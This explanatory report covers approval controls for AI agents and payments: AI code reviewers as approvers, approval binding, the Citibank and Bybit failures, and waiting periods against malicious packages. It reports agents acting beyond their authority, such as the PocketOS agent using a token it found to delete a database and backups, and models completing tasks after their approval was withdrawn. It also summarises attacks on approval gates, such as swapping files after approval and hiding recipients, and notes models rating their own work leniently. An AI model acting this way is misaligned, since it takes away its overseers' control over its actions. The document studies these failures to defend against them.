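Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do as executor. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open source project. When the agent pushes code, automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, don't start until a human clicks "Approve and run workflows". Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this step off to get test results faster (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

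Short-lived grants limit how long a lost credential is useful. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would have been harmless if it had expired after the job it was made for. But an agent can send a bad refund in seconds, so even a ten-minute grant is long enough for that. Ana's approval of her own request still doesn't count as a second decision, even with narrow permissions and short grants.

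### AI reviewers that count

One person can also write a change herself and have a program approve it. GitHub (2022) added a setting that blocks approvals by GitHub Actions, its tool for automated workflows, so that users couldn't satisfy the approval requirement without another user's review. GitHub left automated approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for a whole organization or a single repository and limit which files Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests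 by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent.

Together, these features could let one person merge an agent's code without another person's approval. Suppose the shop requires one approval and lets Copilot give it. Ana asks Copilot's agent for a change, Copilot's reviewer approves it, and Ana merges it. Her own approval wouldn't have counted, but she doesn't need it, so the smallest sufficient group is one. Neither announcement rules this out, so a company should test whether Copilot's approval counts on Copilot's own code.

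AI products review their own code far more often than each other's. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found AI reviews on 8.8% of 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own AI-reviewed pull requests. Most of these reviews were probably comments, since the data ends before GitHub introduced Copilot approvals that count. People may also have reviewed the same code.

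Other organizations set stricter or different limits. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, offers an AI approver for low-risk changes in its *PR Routing & Approval*. The approver withholds approval if Cursor's bug or security reviewer is still running after about eight minutes. But if one of those reviewers skipped the latest version of the code, the approver decides without that reviewer's findings. GitLab's proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let each company decide whether approval from GitLab's AI reviewer counts. For regulated settings, it recommends that the AI only give advice and that human review be required. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot's comments don't replace the existing approval process.

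### Who controls the approver list

Changing the approver list should require at least as many people as approving the action itself. Suppose any two of the shop's six finance managers can approve a large refund. If changing the list also takes two of them, those two gain no new power over refunds, because they could already approve one together. If one administrator can change the list alone, she can use that power to get a refund approved without anyone else's agreement.

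Requiring more people to change the approver list than to approve the action doesn't increase the minimum number of people who can get the action approved, and it makes replacing a manager who leaves harder. If one list covers several actions, changing it should take as many people as the strictest action requires. The shop also needs some spare approvers. If it has only two, and both must agree to approve a refund or change the list, one resignation could leave nobody able to approve refunds or appoint a successor.

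"The list" has to include everything that determines whose approval counts. Exempting an account, letting Copilot fill one of the places, or editing an AI approver's instructions changes the rule as much as adding a manager does. Products often let one person make these changes. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*, anyone with the Maintainer or Owner role can add an approval rule and choose its approvers. Any member of a company on Cursor's Team plan can edit the AI approver, while the Enterprise plan limits this to administrators.

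Cursor prevents a pull request from loosening its own review. If a change edits the approval policy, the approver uses the older policy from the main code, or requires a human when it can't find one. But according to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer reads its custom instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. A team that counts Copilot's approvals should require a person to approve any change to those instruction files.

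### Enforcing the roles outside the model

Two papers from 2026 tested designs that separate these roles in software. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system with a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The planner proposes an action, and the gate allows it, denies it or asks a human. If the human doesn't answer, the gate denies the action. The executor checks the approval again before it acts, and the auditor later reviews the log. The agent can't write to the policy file. Jing assumes that attackers can't change the file either, so the experiment doesn't test what happens if the policy's owner changes it.

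Each approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run, and works once. Jing added both properties after tests showed they were needed. One early version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could swap the file after approval. In a real test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. After the executor began checking the file's contents, the number of blocked attacks on approvals rose from 19 to 28 of 31. Another version let some agents reuse an old approval, and making approvals single-use stopped this.

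With no controls, attacks using 117 disguised dangerous commands succeeded 98.3% of the time. A gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. Much of the protection therefore came from the sandbox, which restricts the executor and would help with any approval rule. The final version also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), all because the sandbox allowed access to fewer folders than the gate did.

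The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real one, 5 succeeded, a similar rate, but not the 5 the model had predicted. One deleted a file on a different disk volume without any warning. Jing also fixed the system after seeing it fail on the benchmark, so new attacks might succeed more often.

The most important limit for approvals is that Jing counted requests to a human as executed in the headline results, assuming that the agent grants its own request. This is a sensible worst case for a company whose agents hold their users' logins, but it means the experiment doesn't measure how much a human approver adds. Jing also left out collusion between agents.

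### Relaying, authorizing and executing

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three abilities in systems where several agents pass messages to each other: delivering a message, authorizing an action, and asking a tool to carry it out. In the paper's example, an agent forwards a claim that someone has approved a $100 expense. Forwarding the claim shouldn't let that agent approve the expense, and an agent that believes the claim shouldn't be able to pay without a valid approval.

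Zhu and colleagues define an "authority cut", the smallest number of approvers an attacker would have to control to get a false claim approved. If 𝒬 is the collection of groups whose signatures are sufficient, the authority cut is the size of the smallest group Q in 𝒬:

κ = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬

The authority cut is one for a single signer and two for a 2-of-3 rule. The smallest sufficient group, defined earlier, can be smaller because it also takes into account ways around the rule. The authority cut assumes that a different party controls each credential. If Ana runs two agents that can each sign, a two-signature rule still has an authority cut of two, but she can satisfy the rule alone.

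In one experiment, the researchers gave four models claims with invalid approvals. Nvidia's Nemotron requested the forbidden action in 52.1% of trials and Meta's Llama in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The tool carried out none of these requests because its code was designed to reject every invalid approval, so this result doesn't show that such a check would be as reliable in a real product. The experiment does show why a company shouldn't leave the check to the model.

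The check doesn't establish whether an approved claim is true. In a separate test with Llama, no false claims got through when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut, and all of them did once it controlled enough. A two-person rule might also stop useful work. In another experiment, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims under a 2-of-3 rule. All the tasks were synthetic, and Llama was the only model that qualified for the signer test, partly because of how it had behaved in a pilot. The results show how these controls can fail, but not how often they do in practice.

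### Should an AI be the second approver?

The best argument for accepting an AI as the second reviewer is that there may otherwise be none. In the repositories studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 57.6% of the agent pull requests that received any review were reviewed only by agents. GitHub argued in a November 2026 post, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), that people can't read every line of the growing volume of code. Its most thorough Copilot review takes about 12 minutes and costs $7.90 at the median. In GitHub's tests, it found 67% of known problems, and 73% of its findings were real. The share of all problems it finds is probably lower, because GitHub could count only those that a person or agent had noticed.

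An AI could even be a better second reader than a colleague. If a person notices 50% of bugs and an AI notices 60%, together they catch 80%, compared with 75% for two such people, assuming the two readers' misses are independent. But the figures on correlated errors in the previous section suggest that this assumption is optimistic for a person and an AI, and it is worse for two AIs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

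Using a different model helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by one model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. GitHub found that combining OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% at the same price of $3 per pull request, but the pair still missed about a third of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowers the correlation between errors but doesn't remove the blind spot they share.

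Models may also judge their own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 models and found that they often rated an action more favorably when the conversation implied it was their own, including when deciding whether to approve a pull request. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, and weak or absent for work by other models or people. A reviewer that starts a fresh conversation may avoid this bias, but it can still have the same knowledge gaps as the model that wrote the code.

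The accountability objection is stronger than the accuracy objection because better models don't remove it. A human approver can be asked to explain a decision and can lose their job over it. When AI is involved, GitHub considers "the developer who hits 'Merge'" responsible. If Ana requested the change and Copilot approved it, that developer may be Ana, in which case Copilot's approval hasn't made anyone else responsible for the result.

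An AI approver is also under the control of whoever configures it. A human colleague can refuse a manager's request or report it, but an administrator can rewrite an AI's instructions or switch it off. Agents can also approve each other's work. People can't approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes.

An AI therefore shouldn't count as one of the two people a rule requires. It can still be a mandatory extra check that can block a change. Counting its approval makes more sense for low-risk files. GitHub's controls would let the shop accept Copilot's approval for documentation but require a colleague's for payment code. If a developer works alone, an AI review may catch some of her mistakes, but a thief with her login can also change the AI's settings.

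## Why do several approvers sometimes approve the wrong action?

Several approvers sometimes approve the wrong action because they rely on the same screen or upstream system, or share the same mistaken belief. In 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that sent out $894 million by mistake. In 2025, three signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit unknowingly approved a theft of more than $1.4 billion. Approval binding, which technically ties an approval to the exact action, can prevent some of these failures if approvers also see the action displayed accurately, but it can't prevent them from misjudging what they see.

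### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and sent the lenders far too much. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), an opinion from the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how this happened.

Revlon gave Citibank $7.8 million to pay the lenders interest. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the loan as fully repaid and direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank. Flexcube wired payments out by default, so to keep the principal in the bank, an employee had to tick three boxes, labeled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each.

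Citibank required three people to review the transaction. The first entered it and ticked only PRINCIPAL. The second checked it and emailed a senior manager that the principal was going to the wash account. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed, contrary to the bank's manual, that ticking one box was enough.

Flexcube then showed the second employee a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "YES", and the lenders received the principal as well. He found the error the next morning during a routine comparison of payments. That check could have stopped the transfer if the bank had held the money overnight. Some of the lenders' managers returned about $385 million. Others refused to return about $500 million, while the loan was trading at 20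 to 30 cents on the dollar. A trial court let them keep it, and the Second Circuit didn't overturn that judgment until September 2022.

The second and third reviews added little because everyone misread the form in the same way, and the manager's email described what the second employee believed. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have agreed with them. But even someone who misread the form would have found an $894 million difference by comparing the total leaving the bank with the money Revlon had sent.

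### The Bybit and Binance thefts

Bybit's approvers saw a false display. At least three signers had to approve any transfer from the exchange's cold wallet, a store of currency normally kept offline (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The attackers got in through a developer's computer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used for these approvals, according to an interim investigation covered in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

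Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that on February 21, 2025, the approval page showed the signers a legitimate transaction while their signing devices received a different one, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The hidden transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one that let the attackers empty it. The altered page targeted only Bybit's wallets, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* notes, so Safe{Wallet}'s other customers had nothing unusual to report.

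All three signatures were valid, and each covered exactly the transaction that ran. Bybit therefore had one part of approval binding, the tie between signature and content, but its signers lacked a trustworthy view of that content. A signing device that decoded the data it was about to sign and displayed the transaction in readable form could have given them a second view that the attackers' page didn't control.

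The October 29, 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was even bigger and needed no human approval. According to the company's incident report, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from its wallets. Heffernan (2026) reports in *Binance* that the exchange found no evidence of a key leak, and that the analysis firm TRM Labs saw valid signatures on one blockchain after another.

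The money was in hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) notes that exchanges can authorize payments from these wallets without human approval. One Binance hot wallet had processed more than 31 million transactions, far too many for people to approve individually. Most of the stolen money left in about twenty minutes.

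An exchange can split signing control among several machines so that none can sign alone, but this doesn't help if every machine signs whatever the same service sends it. It isn't clear how far Binance had split control. Heffernan recommends fixing in advance what each key may authorize and checking this in a system separate from the signer. That system could, for example, compare each payment with customers' withdrawal requests and stop all payments if the hourly total became unusually high.

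### Finding the shared source

When all approvers rely on the same source, they tend to make the same mistakes, so adding approvers helps very little. In the online shop, that source may be the agent's own summary of a refund. The shop can find such dependencies by asking where each manager's evidence comes from and who could change it.

It could then give the managers different evidence. One might check the pending refund in the payment system while the other checks the customer's order in the sales database. This works only if the agent can't edit the sales database. Otherwise, a misled agent could make the two records match.

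### How approval binding works

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a simple test for an approval. It protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval, and only if the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They built a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools, that works as follows:

1. **Show the action.** The agent sends the gateway a tool call. The gateway builds the approval screen from the call itself and sends it to the approver's phone. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
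2. **Tie the approval to the content.** The gateway computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. The approver's phone signs a message containing the digest.
3. **Limit its use.** Each approval has an expiry time and works once.
4. **Check it at execution.** The gateway confirms that the approval is valid and unused, then runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent has sent different values in the meantime, nothing runs.

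Let h be the digest the approver signed, T the expiry time, and H the function that computes digests. A system that also lets approvers withdraw their approval should run an action a at time t only if:

H(a) = h, t < T, and the approval is unused and still in force

For the forty refunds in the first section, one approval would cover a list of forty account numbers and amounts. If the agent added a forty-first refund, the digest would change and the gateway would refuse the list. If the agent sent the approved list twice, the second attempt would fail because the approval had already been used. When the shop requires two managers, both must sign the same digest. Otherwise the system might count one manager's approval of a $400 refund and another's approval of a $4,000 refund as two approvals of the same action.

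Seeing an action's exact settings may not tell approvers what it will do. Citibank's form displayed the real settings, and three people misread them. They needed a statement of the effect, such as "$902 million will leave the bank", which software can produce only if it can determine what the settings do.

### A deployment whose approval no longer holds

Suppose Ben approves an agent's new version of the shop's payment code at 2:00. The agent reads his approval at 2:01 and deploys the code at 2:06. Two things can go wrong before the deployment.

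If the agent changes the code at 2:05, a release service that compares digests will detect the change, because the new code's digest won't match that of the code Ben approved.

Or the code might stay the same, but Ben learns at 2:05 that it charges some customers twice and withdraws his approval. The digest still matches, so a service that checks only the code will deploy it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a similar deployment to argue for commit-time authorization, which means checking, when an action takes effect, that a complete and current approval covers that exact action.

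Rereading the approval just before the deployment shortens the gap, but Ben could still withdraw between the check and the deployment. The service has to check the approval and deploy the code in one indivisible step, which is difficult when approvals are stored in a different system from the one that acts. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval system to issue a short-lived, single-use grant, which the other system uses up as it makes the change.

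The paper tested this with a ticket system and a separate approval system. Five models each generated the same request three times for every combination of case and check, which made 300 runs. All 15 runs of each combination ended the same way:

| What happened to the approval | No check | Check that the ticket is unchanged | Reread the approval before acting | Use up a single-use grant while acting |
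|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed valid | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran |
| Withdrawn before the last check | Ran without approval | Ran without approval | Blocked | Blocked |
| Withdrawn after the last check | Ran without approval | Ran without approval | Ran without approval | Blocked |
| Withdrawn, but another valid approval existed | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran |

The single-use grant stays valid until it expires, even if approval is withdrawn after the approval system issues it. In these runs, every withdrawal came before the grant was issued. A short expiry reduces the risk but can cancel legitimate work. On cloud machines with sixteen workers changing different items, 95% to 97% of changes finished within a tenth of a second, so a company could set a very short limit for automated steps.

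A system can also go wrong by mixing parts of different approvals. Suppose Ben approves version 7 of the code. The agent then produces version 8, which Dana approves and later rejects. A careless check might combine Ben's approval, which is still in force, with Dana's, which names the current version, and deploy version 8 although nobody currently approves it. Santos-Grueiro's rule prevents this by requiring all the evidence to belong to the same approval. The paper found this error only in cases built to test for it, not in real products.

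Conditions attached to an approval need the same check. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a bank transfer that a person had approved on the condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment then used up the reserve. The agent framework Agno still made the transfer in all four approved runs with each of three models.

### Precedents in payments and code review

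Banks in Europe already have to bind the code that authorizes a remote payment to its amount and payee, under EU technical standards from 2018, as Kodathala and colleagues describe them. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. This is called dynamic linking. If a customer approves €50 to a bookshop, a thief who intercepts the code can't use it to send €500 somewhere else.

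The amount and payee cover most of what matters about a payment, but other agent actions take more details to describe. The effect of a deployment depends on the code, the target environment and perhaps the state of the database. For an email, the attachments and every recipient matter, including those on blind copy.

The closest precedent in software is GitHub's optional setting that cancels an approval when a later edit changes the code. *Guarded Commits* points out that this ties the approval to the code changes but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or the policy in force at the time. If a security scan reports a flaw after Ben approves, his approval still counts because the code hasn't changed. The shop can block the merge by making the scan a required check, but it has to think of that in advance.

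### How agent products handle approvals

Several widely used agent tools have let through actions that their users hadn't approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had published and fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered the whole action, for example because the prompt left out part of a command. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are across products.

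Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks for building agents. They could measure whether approval was tied to the action in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied them together, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. The audit covered default behavior, and a careful team can close several of these gaps itself. In the researchers' reading, none of the frameworks produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify, so an investigator would have to trust the company's own logs.

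LangChain, another common framework, shows a person the pending action, waits for approval and then runs it without checking whether anything has changed. Santos-Grueiro tested this by having the owner change something during the wait. All 28 writes that reached this point went ahead without valid approval. With the added check, the system refused all 28 in matching runs.

### Whether models notice a withdrawn approval

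A company might hope that the agent itself will notice. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During most runs, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool it could use to check the status. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority and no other check stopped it:

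| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

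The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool consistently. Without a signal, the agents could not have detected every change, because their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36. But Sonnet still went ahead in 9 of those 14 cases, and GPT in 8. Notices are worth sending, but Ben could still withdraw after the agent's last check, so the release service has to make the final one.

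Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem. In another experiment, agents fixed real bugs and published the code after the owner had silently withdrawn approval for production. A release service that checked only the code accepted all 12 publications by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, and the code passed its tests every time. With the approval check, none of the 12 reached production. In 11 runs the agent published to a staging environment instead, as its instructions allowed, and in the other it stopped.

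The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. The work it refuses can be a bigger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen approvals out of date. The check also refused some actions because of changes to a field that had nothing to do with the task. A company should therefore tie an approval only to the parts of the record the approver relied on.

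### Keeping and reusing approvals

The design in *Guarded Commits* keeps each approval in a permanent record along with the evidence the reviewer saw. The component that holds the credential acts only if four conditions are met:

1. The agent's route to the action passed through the required approval.
2. The approver decided under the policy version and records that the system fixed when the task began.
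3. The content is what the approver approved, including any edits the approver made.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the case met the conditions for doing so.

The researchers tested the first condition on 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing or wrong approval step, and the checker judged all of them correctly. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. The original content matched its digest in every case where it survived. These tests show that the records are feasible, but not that the design would stop an attacker. The design also assumes one decision-maker per gate, so a company that wants two approvals would have to extend it.

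In the same data, reusing earlier code reviews to save time, but only when the code, test results and policy all matched, would have skipped just 0.9% of reviews and almost never contradicted the human decision on record. For translation, an added rule skipped review for short passages from low-risk sources. Its decisions differed from the human reviewers' in about 63% of the extra cases it skipped. Many of those differences may have been minor edits, but the rule clearly skipped review in cases it was not meant to cover.

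### Testing a truthful display

Kodathala and colleagues used language models as approvers to test how much the display matters. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when they read the gateway's display, which listed both recipients in its title.

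With the gateway's display, the models caught 98% of all the attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Confirming on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a truthful display on the same computer, though it should help if an attacker controls that computer.

No people took part, and people would probably gain less, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers still approved many unsafe requests with the best display. Still, the result suggests that many approvers who seem careless have never seen the relevant fact. When a rule requires two approvals, a truthful display helps both approvers. But if the gateway is wrong, it misleads them both, as Safe{Wallet}'s page did at Bybit.

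### When "Reject" does nothing

An approval step can also fail because no later step checks the answer. Deng and colleagues examined 100 public workflows for n8n, a tool for building automated processes, and ran each one with both an approval and a rejection. They could fairly compare the two outcomes in 59 workflows. In four of these (6.8%), the protected action went ahead after someone pressed "Reject".

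Three of the four workflows never checked which button the person had pressed before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved". All four would pass an inspection that only checked for an approval step. Adding approvers wouldn't help the first three, because the action would go ahead even if everyone refused.

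The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so 6.8% isn't an estimate for all workflows. Even for this kind, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 16%, because the study covered only 59 cases. A company can check its own workflows with little effort by rejecting a harmless test action and confirming that it doesn't happen.

Approved actions also sometimes fail to run. In a separate test, three models carried out 293 of 300 approved actions and none of the 300 rejected ones. Some of the seven unfinished cases were reasonable. In one, for example, a model found a price difference and asked again. The frameworks around the models did worse. After certain pauses, CrewAI recorded people's approvals but never ran 336 of 672 approved actions. Failing to run an approved action is usually safer than running a rejected one, but not when the approved action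 was to cancel a payment.

### What binding can't fix

Binding ensures that the approved action is the one that runs. *Guarded Commits* acknowledges that binding doesn't establish that the approver decided correctly. A manager who sees the correct account number and amount, but wrongly believes that the customer is owed a refund, will give a valid approval to a bad payment. A second manager may catch the mistake if they know something the first doesn't.

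Binding also does little against approver fatigue. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a human approver, an agent that sent one request after another still got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time. Limiting the number of pending requests helps, but an agent can stay below the limit by spacing out its requests.

A bound approval protects only the routes that check it. The token that the PocketOS agent found, for example, would have let it bypass any gateway the company had built. A bound approval also doesn't enforce conditions that nobody wrote into the policy. If the shop's rules don't require customers to return the goods to get a refund, the system won't recheck whether the goods came back.

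Finally, binding makes the gateway worth attacking. Whoever controls the gateway can change what approvers see or run actions that nobody approved, much as the attackers did with Binance's signing service. Changes to the gateway therefore need the same protection as changes to the approver list.

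## When does a waiting period help?

A waiting period helps only if someone learns about the pending action, recognizes it is wrong and can cancel it before the wait ends. A one-week wait would probably have blocked 11 of 21 widely reported software supply chain incidents. In April 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Drift lost $295 million, five days after it switched to a setup with no delay on administrative changes. But in 2021 a slow approval process kept the lending service Compound from fixing a bug for nine days, while users collected tokens they weren't owed.

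### A model of detection

Suppose the online shop holds every refund for 24 hours after approval, and staff notice half of all bad refunds within 12 hours. If the chance of noticing stays the same from hour to hour, staff find half of the remaining bad refunds in each further 12 hours. A quarter are left after 24 hours, so the shop has a chance to stop 75%. For a delay T and a median detection time m, the formula is:

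Share noticed in time = 1 − 2^(−T/m)

The shop then has to multiply this 75% by the chance that cancellation works. If staff cancel 80% of the bad refunds they spot, the delay stops 60% of all bad refunds. If it takes six hours to reach someone who can cancel, the shop can only stop refunds that staff spot in the first 18 hours, and the 75% falls to 65%.

Longer delays bring diminishing gains. If staff took a median of 12 hours to notice a bad refund, they would notice 90% of them within 40 hours, but reaching 99% would take 80 hours.

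How long it typically takes to notice a bad refund depends on who is looking. If the shop approves a refund on Friday evening and pays it on Saturday evening, the 24-hour wait may not include a single working hour. If nobody is notified, the wait only delays a bad refund. The notice should go to someone who didn't approve the refund, and the payment system, not the agent, should write it.

### Delays in current products

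GitHub lets a company delay a deployment by one minute to 30 days. The timer starts when the deployment job is triggered, not when a reviewer approves it, so if the reviewer takes two days to respond, a 24-hour timer has already run out. A company that wants a delay after approval could put the timer on a second job that starts only once the first is approved. By default, administrators can skip the timer and GitHub's other deployment rules.

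Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a better design for deleting encryption keys. Deleting a key makes all the data encrypted with it unreadable, so AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. The key stops working almost immediately, but the customer can cancel the deletion until the wait ends. If the shop's order system still needs the key, the system fails while the shop can still get the key back. The customer can also set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use the key during the wait.

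Even this design can miss a problem, because some systems hold a working copy of a secondary key and fail only when they next need the main one. If the shop opens its encrypted archive once a quarter, a 30-day wait could pass without an error. A thief would also prefer the shortest wait, but AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* describes an access rule that limits which waiting periods a user may choose.

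Recoverable deletion applies the same idea to files and databases. The system hides the data at once and erases it later. PocketOS's agent deleted a database and its backup in seconds. The company could have restored both if its hosting company had kept deleted volumes for a week and the agent's token couldn't erase them sooner.

Some holds start only after a warning sign. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages (ready-made code that other programs use), applies one when somebody signs in with a recovery code, a backup for people who have lost their usual sign-in device. According to GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026), the account then can't publish packages or create access tokens for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice a thief. The hold ends automatically, so it doesn't protect an owner who is away all week, and it can keep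 an honest owner from publishing an urgent fix.

A company or bank could hold payments in the same way, such as when money is going to a new account number or the request comes from a new device. Recognizing fraud during the hold is difficult because a customer who has been tricked into sending the money may insist that the payment is genuine when the bank calls. The hold then helps only if it gives the customer time to reconsider or talk to someone else.

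### How quickly people find malicious packages

The best evidence on detection times comes from software packages. Attackers who steal a maintainer's login can publish a malicious version that other projects install automatically. Coding agents install packages too, and the person who approves the installation rarely reads the package's code.

In September 2025, attackers took over one maintainer's account and poisoned chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The poisoned versions were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Even with that fast response, an update tool that checks for new versions every few minutes would have picked up the poisoned versions before they were removed.

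An age rule makes a tool ignore new versions until they have been public for a set time. The company using the package doesn't need to detect or cancel anything, because it relies on others to find the problem and on the registry to remove the bad version.

In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, the developer daniakash lists 21 well-known incidents and estimates how long each went on before someone stopped it. A seven-day waiting period would probably have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in 2 and done nothing about the other 8. The success rate would be higher if the list counted only malicious packages, because it includes cases that no waiting period could address, such as Log4Shell, an accidental flaw in legitimate code. But the list can include only attacks that somebody discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is.

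These cases also show where the simple model is wrong. Nineteen of the 21 have a usable duration, with a median of about three days. With that median, the model predicts that people would discover 80% of attacks within a week and all but about one in a thousand within 30 days. But they discovered only 11 of the 19 (58%) within a week, and at least five attacks lasted more than 30 days. Most attacks either caused obvious trouble and ended within days, or stayed hidden for weeks or months. A second week of waiting therefore adds much less than the first.

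Other estimates also point to about a week. Tassio (2026) analyzed detection times in GitHub's security advisory database and recommended a minimum age of eight days. William Woodruff, whose 2025 essay popularized these rules, found that eight of ten attacks had lasted less than a week (cited in Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*).

The defaults are mostly shorter:

| Product | Default wait | What skips it |
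|---|---|---|
| VS Code extensions, automatic updates | 2 hours | Manual updates, new installations, and extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI |
| pnpm, a JavaScript package installer | 1 day | Projects that set the wait to zero |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | 3 days | Security updates |
| Snyk, automatic upgrades | 21 days | Users can't change the length |

Dependabot's default dates from July 14, 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The pnpm default appears in that project's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. Nesbitt is the source for the other two.

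Defaults matter because few projects have set a delay themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (9.2%) adopted one between July 2025 and April 2026. Most of those with a general delay chose seven days. Warnings from automatic security checkers prompted many of the adoptions, and one checker, zizmor, flags anything under seven days by default. Projects may therefore have chosen seven days more because of the checker than because of any calculation.

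An age rule also needs a reliable date. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying code change. Nesbitt points out that code written 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day rule.

### If everyone waits

The main objection to age rules is that they may work only while other people don't use them. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) argues that past detection times come from a period when many targets updated quickly. If everyone waited a week, the first victims might appear a week later. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was discovered after about five weeks because a system that had installed it was running slower than expected.

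This objection is weaker when people can find malware before it infects anyone. Security companies scan new packages as they appear. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm now also scans each package before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes. npm can then block a suspicious package or hold it for a person to review. Scanners are less effective against code written to look harmless. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* warns that as delays become common, patient attackers may write malware that stays inactive until the wait is over.

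Researchers could use Dependabot's new default to test this by comparing how long malicious packages lasted before and after July 2026, and whether more of them now stay inactive for the first three days. Until someone does, the 11 of 21 figure is evidence only about attackers who had little reason to wait.

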